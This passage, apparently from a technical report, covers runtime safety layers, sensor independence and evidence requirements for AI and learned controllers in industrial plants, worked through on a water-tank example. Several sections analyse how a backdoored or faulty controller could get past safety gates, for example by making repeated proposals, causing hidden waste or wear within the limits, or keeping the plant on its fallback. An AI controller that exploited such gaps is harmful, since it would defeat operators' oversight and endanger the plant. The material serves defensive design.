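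| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The probability depends heavily on testing, because a stuck float switch looks the same as a working one until the water rises. For a single switch and valve, it is approximately

λT ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. Suppose the switch and valve together fail in this way once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 per year. With a test every year, the trip fails 1% of the time, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.25%. If the learned controller runs the level up to the switch once a year, the tank would then overflow about once in 400 years instead of once in 100.

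A controller that did this every day would invalidate the calculation. Designers would then have to use the trip's failure rate per hour, and the extra use would probably wear the valve out sooner.

These probabilities describe random equipment failures. The standards also require careful design and development, but a SIL does not include the chance that someone deliberately alters the trip, as attackers did with Triton. A float switch wired directly to a valve has no program to alter, so hardwired devices like this are a good choice where a simple level or pressure limit is enough. But they can't enforce a limit that depends on a calculation, such as the permitted voltage at dozens of buses.

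### Learned controllers behind a safety layer

The grid filters above corrected conventional controllers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a learned controller, trained to switch lines and adjust generators in a simulated 14-bus grid. Before each action, a fixed program simulated the action's effect one step ahead. If any line would exceed its thermal limit, the program substituted a similar action that avoided the overload.

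Over 30 episodes of up to 200 steps, the grid ran for an average of 187.6 steps with this shield and 164.3 without it. The shield also lowered the average peak line loading from 92% to 89% of the limit. But when random actions replaced the learned controller's, the shielded grid ran for only 102.1 steps. This contradicts Malik's description of the shield's protection as independent of the learned controller's quality. An action can be harmless for one step and still leave the grid in a state where no later action can prevent failure. The shield checked whether an action would cause an immediate overload, but not whether the grid could still recover afterwards, so it had no equivalent of a recovery region.

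In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a rule-based gate on a simulated distillation column. A large language model chose new purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows. The gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets, and checked the result against nine limits. If the simulation broke any limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

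At one operating point, a 20% increase in the feed caused the language model to stop holding the specified purity in 6 of 10 runs and use the column's drifting purity as its new target. Rosenthal measured the total deviation from the specification over an hour. The gate reduced the median deviation from 6.4 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77. A conventional predictive controller scored about 0.38 on a wider set of similar tests, so the gated language model was still worse at this task than the controller it would replace.

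The start of the drift passed all nine checks because each new target was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted targets had already drifted, and the gate held the column at them. It even rejected the language model's attempt to return to the specification, because the sudden change would have required a negative flow. Adding one line to the language model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs, which is a better remedy for a known fault, but the gate also limits faults nobody has found. In this test, the gate had an exact model of the column because the same simulator served as both the model and the plant. A gate in a real plant would have a less accurate model.

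### What the protection costs

A cautious safety layer interferes with good commands as well as bad ones. In Rosenthal's experiment, 534 of the safety gate's 590 interventions happened because the specified purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit. The column overshot this limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which the gate counted as a violation. In 221 cases the gate blocked the specification and then replaced it with the same specification. At one operating point it stopped all 50 runs at the first step because it rejected the specification and had no earlier target to substitute.

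The tank has the same problem if an engineer adds the filter and the float switch without comparing their limits. The filter lets the water approach 4.0 m, but the float switch shuts the inlet at 3.9 m. A controller that tends to fill the tank would cause a shutdown each time it did so, although both layers worked as designed. The filter's limit has to be lower than the switch's, for example 3.8 m, and the operator loses the use of the space above that limit.

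*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier safety layer for vehicles could reduce performance substantially even when the learned part had no fault, because its only override was a full stop. The paper's version first sends the violated limits to the learned part so that it can propose another action, and uses the safe action only if that proposal also fails.

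Another drawback is chattering, or rapid switching between controllers. If the tank's monitor switches at 3.76 m and switches back just below that level, a reading error of 0.01 m is enough to change controllers every minute. The usual remedy is to return control at a clearly lower level, such as 3.5 m. Jäger and colleagues note that barrier filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region repeatedly activate and release the correction, which wears out actuators.

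A filter can also create behaviour that neither it nor the controller would produce alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists endless cycles, states that drift away without bound, and unintended resting points. The tank has such a resting point just below the rim, where the filter will hold the water indefinitely if the learned controller keeps requesting 50 litres per second.

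A fallback can create a new hazard. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but the outlet pump then empties the tank from 3.76 m in about 21 minutes. That is dangerous if the water cools a reactor or if the pump can't run dry. A fallback's recovery region therefore needs to account for every process limit, including the minimum water level.

Fallbacks that work separately can fail when combined. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a slow fallback and a fast one, and each kept it within 1 m when used alone with a 0.5-second prediction. The two failures at that setting occurred when the monitor could use both, as it switched directly to the fast fallback during a recovery.

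### A guarantee that survives a new controller

Developers often retrain learned controllers, sometimes daily, so an operator would like to prove the safety layer sound once and then replace the controller without repeating the proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this is possible. Their "generator" is anything that proposes actions, such as a neural network or a language model.

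They begin with a design that looks safe but isn't. The layer tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability α. If the controller can try again after a rejection, and the errors in the tests are independent, the probability of admitting at least one unsafe proposal in k tries is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5%, the chance of at least one error is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This can happen without a malicious controller, because many planners routinely generate several candidates and use one that passes. If the errors are not independent, the chance after ten tries can be anywhere from 5%, when the errors all occur together, to 50%.

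The safety layer can prevent this by certifying a set of actions before it sees any proposal. Suppose the tank's level reading is 3.80 m and the layer allows for an error of 0.06 m, or six standard deviations. It calculates the permitted inflow for 3.86 m, which is 37 litres per second, and certifies every inflow from 0 to 37. The controller gains nothing by making many proposals, because they do not change the set.

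Wan and colleagues' first theorem makes this exact. For the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. The result even covers a controller that knows the true state of the plant and every measurement error, so it also covers one with an undetectable backdoor. Over a whole period of operation, the probability of breaking a safety limit is at most

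Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the layer allows for. Each εₜ is the probability that the layer miscalculates the set at step t, and η is the remaining risk that the design is wrong, for example because the fallback fails. None of these terms depends on the controller.

In the tank, an error of more than six standard deviations has a probability of about two in a billion per reading, so Γ is about 0.1% for a year of readings at one a minute. If the layer uses a fixed calculation like the one above, every εₜ is zero. With an assumed η of 1%, the risk for the year is at most 1.1%. A layer that used random simulations and made a mistake once in a million steps would add 53 percentage points to the bound, making the bound almost useless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the only statistical part of the layer be its estimate of the plant's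 state.

The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break in practice:

- The controller must have no other route to the equipment. If it can also write directly to the valve's PLC, the certified set no longer limits it.
- The set must not depend on unverified claims by the controller. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence gives a faulty controller a way around the layer.
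- The fallback must be certified separately, and every action in the set must leave the plant in a state from which the fallback can recover.

Rosenthal's gate failed the last condition because its fallback was the language model's last accepted target. Repeated proposals were not a problem for it because it used a fixed calculation. Malik's shield also failed that condition because it checked only the next step. Bansal and colleagues allow a second try, which is harmless as long as their check never approves an unsafe action.

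The theorem does not give a method for calculating the safe set for a real plant, which is the hardest engineering work. It also assumes that every command passes through a single layer. A refinery has many valves with separate controllers, and Wan and colleagues say that their risk calculation would have to be redone for several layers acting on different channels.

### When two plant states look the same

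Wan and colleagues' second theorem sets a limit that no safety layer can avoid. Suppose an action is safe in one state of the plant and unsafe in another. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the largest permitted probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action when the plant is in the dangerous state. β is the probability that the layer refuses the action in the state where that action is safe. δ measures how well the available readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always).

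A tank with no outflow meter is filled to 3.8 m. Its outlet pump may be running, or it may have stopped just after the last level reading. At an inflow of 40 litres per second, the level will be 3.86 m after a minute if the pump is running. If the pump has stopped, the same inflow is enough to raise the level by 0.24 m in that minute, so the tank overflows. The readings are the same in both cases when the layer decides, so δ is 0. If the operator accepts an α of 1%, β must be at least 99%, which means the layer will refuse 40 litres per second almost every time, even when the pump is running normally.

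A partial difference between the readings helps in proportion. Suppose an inflow is safe at 3.80 m but not at 3.81 m, and the sensor has its usual standard deviation of 0.01 m. For normally distributed errors,

δ = 2Φ(D ÷ 2σ) − 1

where D is the difference between the two levels, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One reading gives a δ of 0.38, so with an α of 1% the layer must refuse the safe inflow at least 61% of the time. Four sensors with independent errors raise δ to 0.68 and reduce the minimum to 31%, and sixteen reduce it to about 4%. But no number of level sensors would show at the moment of decision that the pump has just stopped. An attacker who replaces the readings can also make a dangerous state look exactly like a safe one.

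Such a plant can still be run safely despite the theorem. One way is for the layer to permit only actions that are safe in both states. In the example, 10 litres per second would be safe whether or not the pump is running, although the level would fall by 0.12 m a minute if it is. The operator could also remove the dangerous state with an electrical connection that closes the inlet quickly whenever the pump stops. If neither is possible, the layer has to use the fallback. A flow meter on the outlet would be better than any of these options if its readings are reliable, because the layer could use them to determine which state the plant is in.

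### Harm within the limits

All of these designs protect only the limits that engineers have written down. In Wan and colleagues' theorem, a bad controller causes more refusals and more use of the fallback, which counts as lost performance and not as a safety failure. For an operator, this could still mean weeks of lost production. A backdoored controller could keep the plant on its fallback without ever breaking a limit by repeatedly proposing actions that the layer will refuse.

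The controller could also wear out equipment. Suppose it alternates the inflow between 10 and 50 litres per second every minute, starting when the water level is 2.0 m. The level moves between 2.00 and 2.12 m, far below the point where the filter, the monitor or the float switch would act, but the valve moves 1,440 times a day, or more than half a million times a year. Stuxnet's creators probably aimed for similarly gradual damage.

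Engineers can add a limit on wear, as Luo and colleagues did for their chillers. But a simple cap on valve movements could prevent the controller from closing the inlet when the tank is nearly full, so the cap must not apply to movements that the safety layer requires.

Waste is harder to limit because someone has to know how much the plant should use. ENEOS reports that its learned controller uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. A faulty version that used 10% more steam than necessary would still show a saving of 34%, so few managers would suspect sabotage.

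A product can also be poor while staying within the safety limits. The specification for Rosenthal's column allowed 1% of the lighter component in the bottom product, while the safety limit was 3%. When the language model drifted, the gate held the column just inside that limit, so the product could contain almost three times the specified impurity. Moving the limit closer to the specification would reduce this harm but would also cause more of the unnecessary interventions that Rosenthal found at the other end of the column.

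In their trials, Luo and colleagues ran a conventional controller on alternate days. This would expose steady waste or wear, but would be much less likely to expose a backdoor that wasted steam on only a few days a year.

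## What makes a measurement independent enough to rely on?

A safety layer with correct rules can still let the tank overflow if it receives a false level. Suppose the water is at 3.8 m but the reading is 2.0 m. With the true level, the filter described in the last section would limit the inflow to 40 litres per second. With the false reading, it permits more than the inlet can supply, so the learned controller gets the full 50 litres per second and the tank overflows in 100 seconds. The separately wired float switch does not use the false reading, so it would still act after 50 seconds.

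This works only if whatever corrupted the level reading has not also disabled the switch. An accident at a British fuel depot showed that engineers can be wrong when they call a switch independent.

### The independent switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London, was filling with petrol. At 3:05 the level shown on the control-room screen stopped rising, although the actual level kept going up. The tank gauge's three alarms all used that same reading, so none of them could sound. By 5:37 petrol was spilling out of the roof, and just after 6:00 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured and the fire lasted five days, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes.

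The tank also had an "independent high-level switch", set above the gauge's alarms and meant to close the incoming pipelines. Staff could test it with a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its working position. The installers thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off. Without it, the switch could pass a test and stop working straight afterwards because of where the tester had left the lever. Testing more often would not have helped, although it makes an ordinary trip more reliable.

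The gauge and the switch failed for different technical reasons, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and nobody established why. The COMAH Competent Authority found that each device's faults had increased reliance on the other.

A third measurement, the petrol flow shown by the pipeline's own monitoring system, could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550 m³ an hour, more than 90 m³ entered the tank every ten minutes while the displayed level stayed the same. But the depot's supervisors had no access to the monitoring system. The gauge software could also raise an alarm when a tank's actual movement differed from its expected movement. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912.

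### What two measurements can share

Two measurements are independent to the extent that no single cause can make both of them wrong. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause does, though Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that almost five decades of study have not produced a generally accepted definition. An operator can work without a definition by listing what the two devices share. For the tank's level sensor and float switch, the list should cover the sensing principle, wiring, network, power supply, software, supplier, calibration and maintenance staff.

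The best field evidence on shared causes comes from Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They work mainly at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, and they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. Their cases show how ordinary the causes can be:

| What the sensors shared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sensing principle | nine level sensors read wrongly because their measuring method did not suit the vessels |
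| Calibration | five pressure sensors read wrongly after staff misjudged how to set their zero point |
| Design data | two level sensors used wrong values from their data sheets |
| Design assumption | four flow sensors failed because the real flow was lower than the designers had assumed |
| Location | three neighbouring pressure sensors had clogged tubing |

None of these faults involved a network, so separate cables would not have prevented them. Two sensors of different types, from different suppliers, would probably have prevented the first fault but could still have shared the wrong design assumption.

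Some shared dependencies are harmless. If the tank's float switch and level sensor use the same power supply, a power cut disables both, but the spring-loaded shut-off valve then closes by itself. The operator has to find the shared causes of failure that leave the inlet open.

### How much a shared cause costs

Suppose the level sensor and a second sensor each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 times. Safety engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a device's failures that also affect the other one. The chance that both fail is then approximately

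((1 − β)p)² + βp

where p is the chance that one fails, here 0.01. The first term covers two separate failures and the second a shared one. With a β of 10%, the result is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about once in 925. The shared term is more than ten times the other.

| β | Both sensors fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 10,000 |
| 1% | once in 5,050 |
| 6% | once in 1,450 |
| 10% | once in 925 |
| 15% | once in 640 |
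| 100% | once in 100 |

A third sensor of the same kind barely helps. If the shared cause affects all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 times, compared with once in 925 for two. Replacing one of the two sensors with a different type would be a better use of the money.

The standard for safety instrumented systems gives a β of 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. Hauge and colleagues suggest 15% for level, pressure, temperature and flow sensors, compared with 6% in an earlier industry handbook. Of the 112 dangerous failures of these sensors that automatic checks had missed, 32 belonged to a common-cause event. The 15% figure is an average over installations that differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment. Still, it suggests that many reliability calculations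 for duplicate sensors have been too optimistic.

All of this assumes that faults arise by chance. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) considers an intruder on the network between plant and controller who can alter commands and readings. If both level sensors report over that network, β is 100%, and the intruder also chooses when they fail, so the once-in-100 figure no longer applies. Ten sensors on that network would protect the tank no better than one against this intruder. For the same reason, a second computer on fast16's network gave an engineer the same false answer.

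### Reading a sensor before the controller

The most direct way to bypass a compromised PLC is to copy the sensor's electrical signal before it reaches the PLC. In a 2022 project at a large factory, engineers tapped the signal wires to find out why pumps and sensors kept having problems. The displays looked normal, but the raw signals revealed failed sensors, misconfigured valves and pumps running improperly, which together reduced productivity by 3%. Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* describes the project and notes that displays filter out the fast variations that show a sensor's health. The case shows that displays can hide faults, but because no attacker was involved, it doesn't show how well a tap would detect deliberate tampering.

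The copied signal also needs its own route to the people who use it. A unidirectional gateway, whose hardware can send data in only one direction, lets the monitor report to staff without giving anyone a way to send data back to the plant. Ginter (2024), whose employer sells such gateways, describes a related method from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body. Engineers put the monitoring devices on their own network and check that the devices physically cannot control anything.

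In the tank, a tap would show the true level of 3.8 m if the PLC were replacing it with 2.0 m, but it would show 2.0 m if the sensor itself were wrong. Control Global's *Sensor monitoring technology can make critical infrastructures less attractive targets for ransomware* describes a real case at a reservoir owned by the US power company Ameren. Its level sensors read too low, so the pumps kept running until the reservoir overfilled and part of the dam collapsed. A tap on those sensors would have shown the same false level.

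A tap can detect a change to a sensor's analog signal only if it is closer to the sensor than the point of interference. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an experiment in which researchers changed a sensor's signal before it was converted into digital data. A network monitor can't detect such a change. SIGA's claim in *Level 0 Hardware for Electrical Signal Monitoring* that the tapping device it sells is "immune to manipulation" is therefore too strong.

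### Measuring the controller's emissions

A processor's power draw and radio emissions depend on the instructions it runs, so measuring them can show whether a PLC is running its usual program. The measurements require no data from the PLC, and a compromised PLC cannot easily hide that its program has changed.

*Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on a Siemens PLC running a small water-level program, which switched on one pump when the level was below 5 and another when it was above 10, on a scale from 0 to 15. The researchers held a loop of wire over the processor, recorded its emissions during normal runs and built a statistical model of them. They then made two small changes to the program that did not alter its running time. One reversed the low-water instruction, and the other raised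 the high-water limit from 10 to 12.

The best model recognised the reversed instruction every time. For the raised limit it had an equal error rate of 13%, meaning that at one setting it accepted 13% of the altered runs and rejected 13% of the normal ones. A simpler comparison did no better than guessing on that change. These errors matter to an operator because an attacker would disable the tank's high-level alarm by raising a limit. A PLC may run its program many times a second, so a monitor would have to combine many runs to keep false alarms down. Combining runs helps only if the errors in different runs are largely independent.

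An attacker can also delete the shutdown commands but keep the check that triggers them. The PLC's emissions then stay the same until the plant needs the shutdown. Van Aubel and colleagues could expose this only by testing the PLC with the process disconnected, which most plants cannot do. They expect the cost of probes and fast oscilloscopes to limit the method to occasional checks on the most critical systems. Emissions also differ slightly between PLCs of the same model, so a profile from one device may not fit another.

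*Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (Han, Etigowni and colleagues, 2017) describes ZEUS, a monitor that uses an inexpensive sensor that does not touch the PLC. ZEUS copies each program as it travels to the PLC and works out every path the program can take. It runs these paths with the PLC's outputs switched off, records the PLC's emissions, and trains a neural network on their frequencies. In tests with ten control programs on a commercial PLC, ZEUS distinguished legitimate from malicious runs with 98.9% accuracy. It therefore misclassified about one run in 90, which is a lot for a program that runs continuously.

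ZEUS needs a trustworthy copy of the program. If someone alters the program on the engineering workstation before sending it, the altered version becomes the reference. Han and colleagues also exclude forged sensor data from the attacks they consider. In the tank example, a PLC that receives a false level of 2.0 m and correctly leaves the inlet open produces normal emissions.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that neural networks trained on power measurements work well in controlled settings but typically need labelled examples of malicious behaviour, which operators rarely have.

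### Sound, vibration and motor current

Physical signals such as sound and flow can also show what a machine is doing. *Implementing SCADA Scenarios and Introducing Attacks to Obtain Training Data* (2019) describes a small rig that pumped water between containers, with a PLC set to report normal values whatever happened. In one attack, the pump kept running after the water had reached its limit. The network traffic looked normal, but a microphone picked up an unusually high peak at 300 Hz. In another, a valve stayed open and water ran out, which changed the flow readings.

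The microphone provides more convincing evidence than the flow and temperature readings, because those came from the rig's existing sensors, which a real attacker might also falsify. The experiment also showed how hard it is to tell an attack from an ordinary change in the process. A pump sounds different when it is worn, when the water is warmer or when someone opens a second outlet.

WaterWorld's *Water infrastructure at risk* recommends that water utilities measure flow, pressure or electrical current separately and compare the results with what the control system reports. In the tank, a current sensor around the outlet pump's power cable would show within a second or so that the motor had lost power, which would help with the last section's problem of a pump that stops unnoticed. It would detect a broken shaft or a blocked pipe less reliably, because the motor can keep drawing current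 when little or no water is moving.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Small manufacturing differences give each sensor a slightly different pattern of random error. *NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) used these patterns to identify 44 sensors of six types in water-treatment and distribution systems, with up to 97% accuracy. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes a harder test, in which the method correctly identified all 20 sensors of the same model on one tank.

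A sudden change in the fingerprint can reveal that someone has replaced a sensor or is interfering with its signal. But the fingerprint only shows which sensor a reading came from, not whether the reading is right. A genuine sensor with a bad calibration passes the test, and so do old readings replayed from the right sensor, because they contain its noise. Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose a challenge-response version, in which the operator also checks how the sensor responds to a deliberate change.

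The method takes time as well. Suppose two level sensors differ only in the spread of their errors, 0.010 m for one and 0.011 m for the other. Telling them apart with a margin of three standard deviations takes about 450 readings, or seven and a half hours at one reading a minute. The method could therefore expose a replaced sensor, but it would be too slow to prevent an overflow.

### Grid meters, gauges and rounds

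Power grid operators can compare distant points at the same instant using phasor measurement units, meters that record voltages and currents with synchronised clocks. In *Automated Anomaly Detection in Distribution Grids Using μPMU Measurements*, Jamei, Scaglione and colleagues (2016) used a smaller version on local distribution grids to detect faults and attacks on automatic equipment, and tested their method on real and simulated data. If a switch reports that it is open while a meter beyond it still shows current from that line, one of the two is wrong. However, the meters usually share a time source because they take their time from satellites. They also protect the grid's state estimate only if the operator secures the right ones.

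Mechanical gauges share much less with the control system. In one case that Hauge and colleagues reviewed, two pressure sensors sent the control room lower values than the mechanical gauges beside the pipes showed. Staff noticed the difference only by chance, and nobody found the cause.

Regular rounds would make such a discovery less dependent on luck. Suppose someone reads a sight glass, a transparent tube that shows the tank's real level, once an hour. If the water rises from 2.0 m at full speed, there is only a 28% chance that a round falls within the 17 minutes before the tank overflows. Rounds work much better against slow manipulation. The false drift of 0.002 m a minute that no residual test could detect would open a 12 cm gap between the reported and real levels in the first hour. Anyone could see that gap by checking the glass, and almost 16 hours would remain before the overflow.

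Rounds are cheap to introduce, but people skip them or copy the number from the screen. Idaho National Laboratory, which develops engineering methods against cyberattacks for the US Department of Energy, ranks procedures as less effective than changes to the equipment.

### Safety filters that expect false readings

A safety filter can also allow for false readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows everything about the plant and the defence and can set the readings of up to s of the plant's p sensors to anything. The filter does not know which sensors are compromised, so it checks, for every group of p − s sensors, whether a single state of the plant could explain all their readings. It then permits only commands that are safe in every state that passes this check.

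For the tank, with one decision a minute, the rule is

4.0 − Lₖ₊₁ ≥ 0.7 × (4.0 − Lₖ), for every plausible level Lₖ

where k counts the minutes. The water may use up at most 30% of the remaining space in a minute, which at 3.8 m again gives a largest inflow of 40 litres per second. Suppose the true level is 3.8 m and one sensor falsely shows 2.0 m. Leaving out noise, the result depends on the number of sensors:

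| Level sensors | Plausible levels | Largest permitted inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 30 litres per second |
| 2 | 2.0 m and 3.8 m | 40 litres per second |
| 3 | 3.8 m | 40 litres per second |

Two sensors are enough for safety because the filter acts on the higher reading. A third helps when a false reading is too high. If the water is at 2.0 m and one of two sensors shows 4.0 m, the filter never lets the tank fill. With three sensors, the filter rejects the false reading because the other two agree.

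When an attacker controls up to s sensors, the filter can generally identify the true condition if the sensors left after losing any 2s would still determine it. If the system can tolerate losing any s sensors but not any 2s, a finite number of conditions stay plausible. If losing some set of s sensors would leave the condition undetermined, some attacks are undetectable. But the operator may not need to know the full condition. Suppose a tank has three level sensors and two thermometers, only the level has a safety limit, and temperature doesn't affect the level. An attacker who controls one sensor can create doubt about the temperature but not the level, so the operator can still enforce the limit.

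Real sensors are also noisy. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) allow for an error of up to a fixed size in each true reading, so each plausible condition becomes a small range. They tested the filter on a drone that had to stay inside a boundary, with two sources for each position and speed. In simulations and real flights, the drone stayed safe under sensor attacks that made it behave unsafely without the filter. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the proof to plants that a linear model does not describe well.

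The guarantee holds only while at least one command is safe in every plausible condition. Suppose the tank must also stay above 1.0 m, and two sensors show 1.0 m and 4.0 m. If the filter allows for an error of 0.06 m, the level has to rise if the first sensor is right and fall if the second is right, so no command qualifies. When no command qualified for the drone, it received a command to stop and hover. A tank could hold its level steady, but many chemical processes have no equivalent of hovering.

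The calculation can also become too large. With 50 sensors and three of them false, there are 19,600 groups to check at every step. Choosing s is a more basic problem, because the proofs are stated in terms of the number of sensors, while an attacker gains control of networks, suppliers and workstations. If one intrusion can reach all three of the tank's level sensors, s is 3, and the third sensor adds no protection.

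### Does every added sensor add a risk?

Each new sensor can fail and gives an attacker another target. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor weaknesses, covers sensors that respond to physical signals they were never meant to measure. These sensors may give false readings even without a network connection. If a new sensor can stop the plant, a fault or false reading could cause an unnecessary shutdown.

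How serious this is depends on how the operator combines the readings. Suppose each high-level sensor misses one in 100 real high levels and gives a false signal once in ten years. Suppose also that a tenth of each kind of failure has a shared cause, and that staff fix a false signal within a day.

| Arrangement | Missed high level, no shared causes | Missed high level, a tenth shared | False shutdown, a tenth shared |
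|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | once in 100 | once in 100 | every 10 years |
| Two, either can shut the inlet | once in 10,000 | once in 925 | every 5 years |
| Three, two must agree | once in 3,400 | once in 805 | every 100 years |

The two-sensor arrangement misses far fewer high levels than the vote if the calculation ignores shared causes of failure. Including them nearly eliminates that advantage, while the vote avoids almost all the false shutdowns. The objection therefore holds for a sensor that can trigger a shutdown alone, but is much weaker against voting. An attacker would also have to falsify readings from two of the three sensors, which is a real obstacle if the sensors use different measuring principles and separate wiring.

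*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) recommends such two-out-of-three voting to detect unusual readings early. A monitor that only raises an alarm avoids false shutdowns, though staff still have to investigate every alarm.

### Protection that needs no reading

Cyber-informed engineering asks engineers to limit what an attack can do to the plant, in addition to making the attack harder. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives questions for each stage of a system's life. Lampe and Gold, who work at the laboratory, apply the method to control loops and describe three kinds of physical protection. In the tank, they could look like this:

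- **Replacement.** A float on a lever closes the inlet as the water rises, and no PLC is involved.
- **Redundancy.** The inlet opens only if both the PLC and a float switch permit it.
- **Boundary.** An overflow pipe at 3.9 m carries away up to 50 litres per second.

The overflow pipe is the most robust of these because it doesn't depend on any measurement or command. Even if the outlet pump stops and every sensor shows 2.0 m, the pipe can carry away the whole inflow.

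Lampe and Gold also advise removing digital functions that a plant doesn't need. Many pump drives now take their settings from a software tool, so someone with access to that tool could change the settings. A drive with small physical switches on its housing has fewer functions, but an attacker would have to stand in front of it to change its settings. The engineer has to weigh this added security against the efficiency and convenience of the newer drive.

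Physical protection also has drawbacks. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that it is hard to apply across a large plant because engineers often have to design it for one specific situation. An overflow pipe is fine for water, but if the liquid is petrol, the pipe needs to drain somewhere safe. At Buncefield, the walls built around the tanks to hold a spill leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through. Staff had seen some of the joints leak before the accident, but nobody had repaired those leaks.

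Security standards may not prompt operators to consider such measures. In May 2026, Lampe told a NIST audience that engineering controls were a gap in the institute's catalogue of security measures (*Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*). An operator could therefore implement every measure in the catalogue and still have a tank with no overflow pipe.

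## What evidence should an operator demand of an AI controller?

An operator should first find out whether the AI can move any equipment. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. One reason for the uncertainty, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), is that the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are typically separate parties, and none of them documents whether the combined setup can send commands.

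A safety layer limits only the commands that pass through it, so the operator needs a list of every route from the AI to a valve or pump. Someone should then test the list by trying to send a command along each route that is supposed to be closed.

### Hazards before performance

Hazard analysis identifies what the controller's commands could do to the plant. Because the controller may have a concealed fault, engineers should assume it can give the worst command at the worst moment. If the tank's inlet is fully open when the outlet pump stops, the water rises from 2.0 m to the rim in 6 minutes 40 seconds. If the controller closes the inlet and leaves the pump running, the tank empties in about 11 minutes. The analysis shows how quickly the protection has to act, though not whether the controller has a fault.

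The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners also advises operators to consider whether an established technology would be enough. The tank might not need an AI controller, because one line in the PLC's program can close the inlet at a chosen level.

The guidance gives the fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system succeeds if it reduces downtime by 25%, lowers maintenance costs by 15% and improves equipment effectiveness by 10%. A model with a concealed fault could meet all three targets. For a system that controls equipment, the operator should also measure danger, such as how often the AI requests a command that the safety layer refuses.

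### Checking the simulator

A controller can pass every test on a simulator that misrepresents the plant, so engineers should first check the simulator against the plant. The tank has a cross-section of 10 m², so with 50 litres per second flowing in and 30 flowing out, the water should rise 1.20 m in ten minutes. A simulator that wrongly uses 12 m² predicts 1.00 m. The 0.20 m difference is about 14 times the sensor's error, so a single ten-minute test can reveal the mistake.

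But suppose the tank narrows to 8 m² above 3.5 m, and the simulator leaves this out. A test that starts at 2.0 m and stops at 3.2 m would still agree with the simulator. To find the error, the engineers would have to fill the tank almost to the rim, with staff beside it and the float switch working. Conditions too dangerous to create in the plant remain unchecked, and a fault would often do the most harm in those conditions.

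CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system in stages, starting with simple simulations because engineers can repeat them quickly. More realistic tests follow on equipment outside the live plant, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real controller runs a simulated process. The AI system should go into the plant for further testing only after these stages.

### How much do clean tests prove?

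Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%. Solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI controller passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

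| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one real demand a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 577 years |

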